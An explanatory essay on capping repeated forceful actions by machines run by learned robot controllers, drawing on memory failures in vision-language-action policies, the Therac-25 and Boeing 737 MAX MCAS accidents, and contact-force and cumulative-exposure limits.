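# Limiting repeated forceful actions and logging overrides in machines run by learned controllers

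## Learned controllers, actuators and the problem of repetition

A repetition limit caps how many times a machine may perform a forceful action in a given period, or how much total effect those actions may have. A forceful action is a single movement or discharge, such as a press, a kick or a burst of heat, that could injure someone or damage something if it lands in the wrong place or happens too often. Repetition limits are older than machine learning, but they matter more now because companies are using learned controllers to run motors, valves and brakes. A learned controller, which roboticists call a policy, is a program that turns sensor readings into commands. Engineers train it from recorded examples or by trial and error instead of writing it out step by step. A policy can keep each action within bounds and still do harm by repeating it. When a person or a protective circuit intervenes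 to stop the machine, the people responsible for it need a record of what happened.

### The control loop

All automatically controlled machines run the same loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, the controller uses these measurements to choose a command, and an actuator (such as a motor, valve, brake or heater) turns the command into a physical effect. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats.

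A learned policy for a robot arm often decides several movements at a time. *ActMem-VLA* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the policy usually predicts a chunk of *H* future actions, and the robot carries out the first *s* before the policy receives a new picture of the scene. The policy also seldom drives the motors directly. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed methods for robots that grind, insert, cut and push, and found that the learned part mostly outputs a target position, force or stiffness. A conventional controller then works out the motor torques, which gives engineers a convenient place to check the size of each command.

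An engineer decides in advance what a machine running a programmed sequence will do. Industrial robots worked this way for decades. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins its history with one example, the Litton machines that fetched parts from shelves at a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979. According to a mid-2026 *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, the industry calls welders and palletisers "deterministic", meaning that they follow fixed rules to a constant result, while it calls humanoid robots that do several jobs "probabilistic".

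Factories buy programmed machines to repeat the same actions all day, but these machines differ from learned controllers in how they respond when a step fails. If a programmed press doesn't seat its part, it does whatever the engineer wrote for that case, perhaps three retries and then an alarm. Engineers sometimes forget to limit the retries, but a reviewer can find the omission by reading the program. How often a trained policy retries depends on what its training examples happened to contain, and a reviewer can't determine this by inspecting the millions of numbers that training produced.

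### Why a policy without memory repeats itself

Many of the most capable general-purpose robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and an instruction in words and output movements. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, most of them at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, note in *MEM* (2026) that many state-of-the-art VLAs act only on the current observation, with no memory of earlier ones.

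Such a policy can be written as π(*A* | *o*), the probability of action *A* given the observation *o*, which consists of the current images and joint positions. This probability doesn't depend on how many times the robot has already tried the action, so the thirtieth attempt is just as likely as the first if the observation is the same.

Many of these policies generate each action from random noise, so the same image gives the same odds of each movement rather than the same movement every time. This randomness does not reliably prevent repetition. Suppose a policy presses with probability *p* whenever it receives a certain image, and each draw is independent. The chance of *k* presses in a row is then *p*ᵏ. At *p* = 0.99, the chance of thirty in a row is about 74%, and the average run lasts roughly a hundred presses.

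Pala, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *MemBodied*, call the underlying problem temporal state aliasing, meaning that the same view can require different actions depending on what came before. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that must weigh an apple and then put it in a basket. The robot holds the apple above the scale both before and after weighing it, and the two images are nearly identical. It should lower the apple the first time and carry it to the basket the second time. A policy without access to history may weigh the apple again, skip the weighing, or hesitate.

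Pala and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated task where a robot has to find the correct orientation for two batteries. After a wrong attempt, the dashboard meter falls back to rest, and the image no longer shows which orientation the robot tried. From that point, the policy without memory made a median of four further attempts and solved the task in 8 of 20 runs. A version with memory usually needed one further attempt and solved the task in 20 of 23 runs.

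Real robots have the same trouble. Zhao and colleagues tested a robot arm on pressing a button three times and then moving aside. The memoryless policy succeeded in 15% of 20 trials, and the version with a memory of its own past actions succeeded in 35%. When Torne and colleagues had a robot count scoops of coffee into a grinder, the memoryless policy chose correctly whether to add another scoop 50% of the time, no better than chance. They also describe robots without short-term visual memory getting stuck indefinitely while wiping a surface or washing a plate.

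Some of these failures involve stopping too early rather than repeating an action. In another of the simulated tasks in *MemBodied*, which involved swapping two blocks, the memoryless policy pressed the "finished" button too early in 41 of 50 runs. A policy that can't count can do too few rounds or too many, and too many is the harmful error when the action is forceful. Ordinary success rates can also hide the extra rounds. Zhao and colleagues found that their memoryless baseline scored close to 100% on several tasks in a benchmark designed to test memory, and concluded that a policy could meet the success condition just by repeating its actions in a loop.

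Many papers in 2026 try to prevent repetition by giving the policy a memory. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports mean success of 70.8% on its counting tasks, against 28.8% for a policy without memory. But a counter that is wrong about three times in ten offers little protection, and another memory method in the same comparison scored 22.5%, worse than no memory. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) acknowledges that a robot can repeatedly fail to press a button because of poor alignment, force or timing, even when its memory correctly marks the press as the next step.

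I think the more serious mismatch lies in what these memories store.

Memory systems in learned controllers are meant to help complete tasks, so they track progress, which doesn't include failed attempts. *AGM* (2026) found that a progress memory which advanced after every attempt could perform worse than no memory. The long-term memory in *MEM* deliberately leaves out failed attempts because the human demonstrations used in training rarely contain them. Its short-term video memory does hold recent failures, but for 54 seconds at most in the experiments. Leaving out failures is sensible for getting a bowl into a cupboard, but a count meant to protect people has to include them, because a press that fails pushes just as hard as one that succeeds.

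### Limits on size and limits on number

In a hypothetical assembly cell, a robot arm run by a learned policy presses clips into a panel. Each press applies 120 newtons, about the weight of 12 kilograms, for 0.3 seconds. A check in the arm's lower-level controller blocks anything above 140 newtons. The policy tries again every 2 seconds for as long as the camera shows the clip unseated.

If a worker's hand is caught between the clip and its seat, the arm presses the hand. The hand keeps the clip from seating, so the next image again shows an unseated clip and the arm presses again, and this repeats for as long as the hand is trapped. Every press passes the check, since 120 is less than 140. After a minute the arm has pressed the hand 30 times, for 9 seconds in all, and the system has registered no fault. The policy may fail to react because the panel hides the hand from the camera, or because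 its training never included a hand, even one in plain view.

The 140-newton cap is a magnitude limit, which restricts the size of a single action. It requires *F*(*t*) ≤ 140 N at every moment *t*, regardless of earlier presses. A repetition limit requires something like *N*(*t*, *W*) ≤ *N*max, where *N*(*t*, *W*) is the number of presses in the last *W* seconds. Such a limit would still allow the first few presses to land on the hand but would prevent the rest.

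More refined limits on force don't by themselves limit repetition. Zhang and colleagues define safe contact by a force envelope over time, with bounds on magnitude, rate of change and impulse, which is force multiplied by duration. Each press in the clip cell delivers 36 newton-seconds. If engineers apply the impulse bound to each contact separately, a bound that allows one such press also allows thirty.

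A limiter is the logic that counts actions and blocks the excess. It is of little use unless it works whatever the policy commands, so it is a kind of interlock, a protective device or circuit that prevents an action unless stated conditions hold. A familiar example is the switch on a guard door that keeps a machine from running while the door is open. An interlock checks only its own condition, so this switch can detect that the door is closed but not whether someone is inside. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarises a February 2019 case, drawn from a US workplace-safety record, in which a worker troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm then struck the worker, rupturing their intestines.

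An override occurs when one source of command, human or automatic, blocks or replaces a command from another. Many laws and robotics papers call this an "intervention". An interlock overrides the policy when it blocks a press that the policy has commanded. A worker who hits the stop button also overrides the policy, as does a safety filter, which is software that checks each command and alters the ones that fail.

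### Strong actuators around people in 2026

Learned controllers now run machines strong enough to make the clip cell a realistic case. Mint reports that humanoids from the Oregon company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, and that other makers are aiming at warehouses, construction sites and eventually homes. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), enough to be a hazard if they lose power and fall. Unitree, a Chinese maker, launched its H2-X for security patrols and rescue with videos of the robot kicking dents into car doors, according to Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* (2026). Humanoid makers told the *Journal* that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is studying what happens when a humanoid loses stability, and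 expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

In an incident reported in 2026, a dancing robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked dishes and chopsticks off a table while three employees ducked its arms and struggled to hold it, and one of them tried to reach its control app. *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying* (Min, 2026) reports Haidilao's explanation that the robot had moved closer to a table than usual at a guest's request and that the cramped space affected its movement. The company denied a malfunction. An employee added that someone had accidentally set off a more vigorous dance mode, according to *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, but both come from the restaurant's side. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Restaurant Service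 Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026) covers this case and one in Houston, and leaves open whether the robots malfunctioned or staff operated them improperly. The Cupertino case is weak evidence about learned policies because the robot was remote-controlled and performing a dance. It is better evidence about overrides, since three employees using their hands and a phone app were slow to stop the robot's arms.

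The other cases are documented by little more than video. In a clip that spread in early June, a Unitree G1 kicked a child in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* relays a short local report that the child was not seriously hurt and that the mother thought the staff were slow to react, but it gives no cause. The same article describes a school sports day in the region a month earlier, where a robot tripped and then kicked repeatedly at the performers around it. Of these cases, this is the closest to a repeated forceful action. NDTV attributes the fall to the robot's confusion at the crowd but gives no basis for that explanation.

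In September a robot in China kicked its developer during a demonstration, knocking the remote control out of his hand, and he dodged a second kick. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, a Romanian report that cites Reuters for that incident, also describes a shop robot in Saratov, Russia, that made kicking movements at a customer who had pushed it, until employees stepped in. The newspaper lists programming, contact sensors and a remote operator as possible explanations for the Russian robot's movements, and does not treat the footage as proof that the robot chose to attack. Unitree had not explained why an H2-X lost its lower right leg when it landed from a sideways jump in front of an audience the day after its launch. Footage of a robot's movements cannot show whether a learned policy, a stored routine or a remote operator sent the command.

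## Two accidents in which a machine repeated a harmful action

The clip cell is a made-up example, but two real accidents followed much the same course. In 1985 an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, activated a radiation therapy machine five times on one patient while its display showed that no dose had reached her. In 2018 a function in the flight software of a Boeing 737 MAX trimmed the nose down at least 26 times in six and a half minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

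Neither machine used learned control. One programmer wrote the radiation machine's software by hand in assembly language, and the aircraft's function followed a fixed control law. Engineers had deliberately built the repetition into both designs, and reviewers could in principle have found it before the accidents.

### The Therac-25 in Hamilton

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a medical linear accelerator. It sped up electrons and aimed them at a tumour, either directly or after converting them to X-rays. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) used lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct six massive overdoses that occurred between June 1985 and January 1987. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL chose to leave some of these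 out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software, including to check the position of the turntable that moved the right equipment into the beam.

When the software detected a fault, it could either suspend or pause the treatment. After a suspend, the operator had to reset the whole machine. A pause kept all the settings, and the operator could resume by pressing one key, "P" for proceed. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, the operator could resume this way up to five times before the machine suspended the treatment.

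On 26 July 1985 a 40-year-old woman came to the Hamilton clinic for her 24th treatment for cervical cancer. The machine shut down after five seconds with the error message "H-tilt". The display showed "no dose" and a treatment pause, so the operator pressed P, which was standard procedure. The machine shut down the same way again. Leveson and Turner count four retries after the first attempt, with the machine suspending treatment after the fifth pause. The sidebar gives five, but on either count the software allowed at least four retries.

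The woman described a burning sensation, like an electric shock, in her hip. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with the machine, and the clinic treated six more patients on it that day without incident. Four days later the woman was in hospital. An AECL technician eventually estimated that she had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), when a typical single treatment is around 200. She died of her cancer that November. The autopsy noted that, had she lived, she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the overdose.

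The Therac-25's repetition limit worked and locked the operator out, but it counted key presses rather than radiation dose. Nobody knows how the dose was split among the five attempts. If it was split evenly, each attempt delivered 2,600 to 3,400 rads, or at least 13 ordinary treatments. In that case, the patient had received a serious overdose before the operator first pressed the P key, and no limit on key presses could have prevented it.

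Capping the accumulated dose instead would have helped only if the machine had measured the dose correctly, and the display showed no dose. A US Food and Drug Administration memo, written after one of the accidents and quoted in *The Operator Interface*, pointed out that the software did not warn the operator when the ion chambers, which measure the beam, were saturated and therefore past the top of their range. It is not established that this happened in Hamilton, but a counter that summed the displayed doses would still have been at zero after five readings. A cap on an accumulated quantity therefore also requires a sensor that doesn't fail along with the machine.

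The key press was a weak re-arm condition too. It required a human action, but the machine showed the operator very little information to base a decision on. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, since most had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and someone who has pressed P that often without harm will press it again.

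AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position, redesigned that part, and claimed that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more probable cause, because the accident resembled a later one in Yakima, Washington. In November 1985 Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end in a suspend, which would have removed the one-key restart. AECL instead cut the maximum number of retries from five to three. If each activation delivered an equal share of the dose, as assumed above, three would still have delivered 7,800 to 10,200 rads. A consultant hired by the clinic had also recommended a device independent of the computer to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time.

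Other hospitals learned little from Hamilton. On 1 August AECL wrote to four US users, telling them to check the turntable by eye and to stop treatment if they got an H-tilt message with an incorrect dose. It did not mention that anyone had been hurt. In February 1986 AECL told the Yakima hospital that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. It made the same two claims to a hospital in Tyler, Texas, after an overdose there on 21 March. Tyler put its machine back into service on 7 April, and the machine overdosed another patient four days later. The hospitals' own records were sometimes incomplete too. In the first of the six accidents, in Marietta, Georgia, the clinic had no printout of the treatment because the printing feature was disabled.

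### How MCAS re-armed itself

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Tilting it, which pilots call trimming, pushes the nose up or down until someone tilts the stabilizer back. On the 737 MAX, an electric motor tilts the stabilizer. Boeing included a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could command this motor without any action by the pilots.

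MCAS was meant for rare situations in which the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too high. It trimmed the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder on the control column to raise the nose further. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), MCAS originally became active when a pilot was flying by hand, the wing flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

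A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with a trim switch on the control column, but using the switch also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new nose-down command without taking earlier events into account. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switch to bring the aircraft fully back to neutral trim, in which case each new command would start from a safe position.

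The assumption carries a great deal of weight. If the *i*-th command moves the stabilizer nose-down by *dᵢ* and the pilot then restores *rᵢ*, its position after *n* rounds is

*sₙ* = *s*₀ − Σ(*dᵢ* − *rᵢ*)

where *s*₀ is the starting position and lower numbers mean more nose-down. As long as the pilot restores everything each time, *n* can be large without the aircraft getting any closer to a dive. If the pilot restores less than MCAS takes, the shortfall accumulates, and nothing in the original reset logic kept track of it. The reset depended on the pilot's having touched the switch, however briefly. An override by the pilot was what re-armed the function the pilot was overriding.

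The crew could stop it more thoroughly with two cutout switches between the pilots' seats, which disconnect power from the trim motor. The crew then has to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

### The flight before the accident

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a two-month-old Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the installation test didn't detect the error. That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as Lion Air 043.

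Just after take-off the captain's column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall, and it shook until landing about 96 minutes later. The captain compared the instruments, concluded that his own were wrong, and had the first officer fly. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, told them the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain decided the stabilizer was running away and cut power to its motor with the cutout switches. When he switched the motor back on a few minutes later, the nose-down trimming returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

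That override succeeded, and it included a test of whether the fault was still there. After the flight, the captain recorded in the maintenance log two warnings that the left and right instruments disagreed, on airspeed and on altitude, and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. He left out the shaking column, the runaway stabilizer, the cutout switches and the manual trimming. KNKT found that he had believed the airspeed problem caused the shaking, and attributed the incomplete entry to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were connected. The crew had also moved the cutout switches back to normal after landing, so the engineers couldn't tell from their position that they had been used.

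The engineers in Jakarta worked on the problems recorded in the log. They flushed a pressure-measuring unit, cleaned an electrical connector, and released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning after the tests passed. No warning had directed the crew or the engineers to the angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing had intended every MAX to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack readings disagreed, but the delivered software activated it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought.

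The captain also filed a separate safety report with the airline, which mentioned the automatic trim "running to the wrong direction". The safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30, two hours after the crash. The flight data recorder had also stored the trim commands, but investigators read them only after divers and search crews had recovered the recorder from the sea. Neither record of the override reached the next pilots before they flew the aircraft.

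### Lion Air 610

The aircraft took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The column began shaking as the nose wheel left the runway. At 23:22:33 (KNKT gives times in UTC, seven hours behind Jakarta), the flaps reached their fully retracted position, and automatic trim ran nose-down for about 10 seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again. They were retracted again at 23:25:27, and MCAS started immediately.

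From then until the recording ended at 23:31:54, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands, one every 15 seconds on average, and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots. At 23:28:48 the captain interrupted MCAS and held the switch for 6 seconds, until 23:28:54. MCAS started again at 23:28:59, after the five-second delay.

For more than five minutes the captain mostly responded as Boeing had assumed, and his corrections usually brought the trim back above 5 units, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. Meanwhile the first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and air traffic controllers kept giving the crew new headings. Neither pilot identified a runaway stabilizer. At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The trim was at 5.4 units when the next automatic command began, and the first officer's corrections were much shorter than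 the captain's.

| Nose-down command begins (UTC) | Length | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim recorded | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 units | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 units | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb (42 kg) |

Over these four rounds, the automatic trim ran nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. MCAS could start again after a one-second touch of the switch, just as it had after a six-second correction. By 23:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS activated for the last time at 23:31:53. The recording stopped a second later, and everyone on board died.

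Boeing had also assumed that a pilot could counter MCAS by pulling on the column alone, which moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the stabilizer. The investigators found that this was wrong once the mis-trim had accumulated, according to findings reproduced by AirInsight. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* relays a *Seattle Times* account of a December 2018 simulator test in which the column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter, far fewer than the 26.

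MCAS was not the only cause of the Lion Air crash. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). But less than five months later, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a faulty angle-of-attack reading, killing 157 people according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The preliminary findings, which KNKT summarises, record only four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabilizer, so a cap of, say, ten activations per flight would not have helped that crew.

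### The FAA's remedy

In November 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, which set out the changes the aircraft needed before it could carry passengers again. The directive required new flight control software with three changes directly relevant to repeated actions.

MCAS now needs readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. On both Lion Air flights, the readings differed by about 21 degrees.

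MCAS is also now limited to one activation for each high-angle event that the sensors detect. A pilot's use of the trim switch no longer re-arms it, and a reading that stays high should count as one event however long it lasts. A reading that repeatedly crosses the threshold might still count as several events, which is one reason to have a further limit.

That further limit is on the stabilizer's position, *sₙ* in the formula above, which already reflects everything that MCAS and the pilots have done. The software restricts every MCAS command so that, in the resulting position, the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. The directive limits this position rather than the sum of the stabilizer's movements, although people sometimes describe it as a cap on total movement. Position is a better quantity to limit than the number of activations because it determines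 whether the pilots can hold the nose up.

Some commenters on the draft, including families of people killed in Ethiopia, wanted three or more sources of angle-of-attack data. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't settle it by majority vote, so it can only switch MCAS off. The FAA accepted this because the 737 MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS. This solution would not work for a machine that needs the disabled function to stay safe.

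The directive also made the missing sensor-disagreement alert mandatory. After most MCAS failures, the function now stays off, including on later flights, until someone has carried out maintenance. If that rule had been in force in October 2018, the engineers in Jakarta would have had to explain why MCAS was disabled, whatever the captain had written in the log.

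## Choosing the quantity to limit

A limiter protects people only if it adds up what harms them. The Therac-25 counted key presses rather than the radiation dose that harmed patients. To choose a better quantity, an engineer looks for something physical that predicts the harm, then checks that the machine can measure it reliably. A gear tooth cracks after enough load cycles and a motor's insulation fails when the windings get too hot, and engineers have well-established ways to calculate both. For a robot pressing on a person, they have detailed limits for a single contact but very little on repeated ones.

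### Limits on a single contact

The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes "quasi-static" contact, in which the robot can clamp a body part against something else, from "transient" contact, a brief impact in which the body part is free to recoil.

The specification uses the same table of limits as DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers. A robot may clamp a hand with up to 140 newtons, or strike it with up to 280 newtons if the hand can recoil. The check in the clip cell happens to use the same 140-newton limit, and each 120-newton press on a trapped hand would be within it. The press might still exceed the separate pressure limit, which is 200 newtons per square centimetre for the back of the dominant hand. If the clip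 touches only half a square centimetre of skin, 120 newtons produces an average pressure of 240 newtons per square centimetre.

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz experiment summarised in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers pressed a probe with steadily rising force against 29 body sites on 100 healthy adults, aged 18 to 66, and recorded when the pressure became painful. People differed widely. At the index fingertip of the weaker hand, the median threshold was 58 newtons, but a tenth of the subjects felt pain by 35 newtons and another tenth only above 102. The limit for each site is the third quartile of the pressures at which pain began, so about three-quarters of the subjects had begun to feel pain at or below it.

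DGUV's research institute, by contrast, drew the force limits from 180 publications, aiming for forces that cause harm below the mildest grade on a standard injury scale. The doubling for impact also came from the literature.

Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested volunteers in five groups of 11 to 41 people. To test clamping, they used the same type of hand-cranked device as the Mainz team, and the subject released the pressure with a handheld switch at the first slight pain. To test impact, they swung a padded or narrow-edged pendulum at the subject, a little faster each time, until the subject said stop. The subjects wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense up beforehand.

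People tolerated more force in brief impacts than in clamping, but doubling the clamping limit for impacts was too generous for some parts of the body. The older table allows an impact of 220 newtons on the abdomen, where Behrens and Pliske propose 80. They also repeated the Mainz pressure test on 11 people and got much lower values at many sites, including 70 newtons per square centimetre on the dominant palm, compared with 260 in the Mainz test. They think the Mainz pressures are wrong, and cite a South Korean study with results similar to theirs. Their group was small compared with the 100 people tested in Mainz. However, the two teams' force readings agreed much better than their pressure readings, so the difference may come from how they measured or analysed pressure.

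The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, adds a class of weak robots, called Class I. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a Class I robot has at most 10 kilograms of moving mass, a top tool speed of 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of 50 newtons. The paper says that 50 newtons is below the pain limit for every body area in the Mainz study, and it is below the lowest published limit, which is 65 newtons for the face. But the median Mainz volunteer felt pain at 15 newtons when a small metal probe pressed on the chewing muscle. Even the weakest class of industrial robot can therefore hurt someone, and the three criteria do not limit how often it can do so.

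### Repeated contact in the standards

According to *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as safe if the maximum clamping and impact forces both stay below the thresholds for the body part. The test limits only the magnitude of the force, so thirty 120-newton presses on a hand would pass, just as one would. The shared table has no column for the number of contacts. In its guide, DGUV tells designers to keep contact to a minimum but gives no number.

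Part 2 of the new ISO 10218 covers complete robot installations. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) has a clause on assessing the risk of contact between moving parts and operators, and IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, says the standard limits pressure and force. Neither the clause's title nor the firm's description mentions repeated contact. The clause may still require installers to consider how often contact happens, as machinery risk assessments generally do, but that would be weaker than a numerical cap. An engineer who needs a cap would need to read the full clause to find out whether it contains one.

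A draft report on machinery in general does limit repetition. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), numbered ISO/DTR 21260, sorts contacts by how hard they are and how often they happen. It allows contacts below the pain limit at any frequency, and harder ones at most once per day for the same person. The overview published with it gives these force limits:

| Type of contact | Any number of times | At most once a day per person |
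|---|---|---|
| Brief impact | 44 N | 120 N |
| Clamping | 22 N | 43 N |

The clip cell would not be allowed to press a trapped hand even once under this draft, because 120 newtons is nearly three times the higher clamping limit. The draft applies one set of limits to the whole body up to the shoulders, which partly explains why it is much stricter than the 140-newton limit for hands. It went to a vote in the summer of 2025 and then back to the committee, so it is not in force, but it is evidence of what some experts consider reasonable.

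The once-a-day rule is also hard for a machine to apply, because it counts contacts per person. A robot that can't tell workers apart would have to assume that every contact is with the same worker.

### Exposures that add up

European law already limits one kind of repeated mechanical exposure, the vibration that reaches workers' hands from tools such as grinders. Years of it can damage nerves and blood vessels even though no single vibration does any noticeable harm. The daily exposure is

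*A*(8) = *a* √(*T*/8)

where *a* is the vibration's acceleration in metres per second squared, weighted by frequency, and *T* is the time in hours. The formula converts the day's exposure into the steady vibration that would be equivalent over eight hours. Two hours at 5 m/s² gives 5 × √(2/8) = 2.5 m/s².

Directive 2002/44/EC requires employers to act to reduce exposure once *A*(8) exceeds 2.5, and forbids exposure above 5. The worker in this example is at the lower value. Two hours with a tool that vibrates twice as strongly would bring the worker to the upper value. Since the acceleration is effectively squared, doubling the vibration cuts the permitted time to a quarter. The calculation restarts from zero each day, but the injury builds up over years, so the limit restricts daily exposure without measuring the total damage.

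For metal parts, engineers add up damage over the whole life of the part. Miner's sum is

*D* = Σ *nᵢ*/*Nᵢ*

where *nᵢ* is the number of cycles the part has undergone at load *i* and *Nᵢ* is the number that would break it at that load alone. The rule predicts failure when *D* reaches 1. Suppose a bracket in the clip cell can survive 10,000 presses at a normal load or 2,000 at a higher one. After 4,000 normal presses and 600 hard ones,

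*D* = 4,000/10,000 + 600/2,000 = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7

The bracket has 30% of its life left, enough for 3,000 more normal presses or 600 more hard ones. A bare count of 4,600 presses would not show that each hard press used up as much life as five normal ones.

Miner's sum ignores the order of the loads, but a few large loads early on can start a crack that smaller loads then extend. Real parts can fail well before or after *D* reaches 1, so designers replace them at a lower value of *D*. Resting the bracket does not lower *D*.

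Heat does drain away, which makes a motor's limit quite different. Payne, Miguel and colleagues (2022), in *Keep on Running*, explain how protective relays for large industrial motors estimate temperature from the current. In simplified form,

*C* d*U*/d*t* = *I*²*r* − *U*/*R*

where *U* is the temperature rise, *I* the current, *r* the electrical resistance, *C* the motor's capacity to absorb heat and *R* its resistance to losing heat. The first term on the right is heating and the second is cooling. The relay expresses *U* as a percentage of the limit, and cuts the power at 100%.

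Starting a motor counts as a forceful action because it heats the rotor, the part that turns. The current is very high, and the rotor has almost no time to cool. The relay estimates how much of the rotor's heat limit each start uses by dividing the normal starting time by the time a hot rotor can survive while jammed. If a start takes 8 seconds and the hot rotor can survive 20 seconds, each start uses 40% of the limit. Two quick starts from cold bring the rotor to 80%, and a third would overheat it, so the relay blocks a restart until the rotor has cooled below 60%.

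A stopped motor cools more slowly than a running one because its fan has stopped too. Payne and colleagues describe a 2,000-kilowatt motor that tripped after 10 minutes at about twice its rated load. The operators usually waited 8 minutes after a normal stop before restarting it, but this time the relay kept it off for about 53 minutes. The settings were correct, although the operators suspected otherwise. A fixed limit on starts per hour would have applied equally after a normal stop and an overload.

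The relay's model is simpler than a real motor, which heats and cools at several rates at once, but Payne and colleagues consider it good enough for protection. Some motors also have temperature sensors in their windings, so a second safeguard can act on a direct measurement if the estimate is wrong.

### What to add up in the clip cell

A clip press can damage both the bracket and a trapped hand. Miner's sum suits the bracket. For the hand, an engineer could count the presses, add up their impulse, or add up the energy they put into the tissue. We can compare these measures using a light press of 40 newtons and a hard one of 120, each lasting 0.3 seconds at constant force. We can estimate the energy by treating the hand as a spring with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, which DGUV recommends for devices that imitate a hand in robot tests. Squeezing a spring of stiffness *k* with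 force *F* takes *F*²/2*k* of energy.

| Quantity | Light press | Hard press | Hard press compared with light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 1 | the same |
| Impulse | 12 N·s | 36 N·s | 3 times |
| Energy | 0.011 J | 0.096 J | 9 times |

The count is too crude by itself because it treats the two presses alike and would record a press that got stuck for a full minute as a single action. Impulse captures duration but gives gentle contact too much weight, since resting 12 newtons on a hand for 3 seconds adds as much as a hard press.

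The best physical argument is for limiting energy. Vorndamme and colleagues write that most real injuries, and especially deaths, come from the work the robot does on the body as it keeps pushing after the first impact. But the limit has to apply to the energy that goes into the person, which differs from the robot's kinetic energy. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to take small objects from people's hands and added a safety filter that keeps the arm's kinetic energy below 0.30 joules. Contact forces stayed under 10 newtons in 360 trials with 12 people. The filter checks the energy at each control step, so it limits magnitude but would allow any number of gentle touches. It would also be the wrong check for a clamped hand, because an arm squeezing a hand against a panel barely moves and has almost no kinetic energy.

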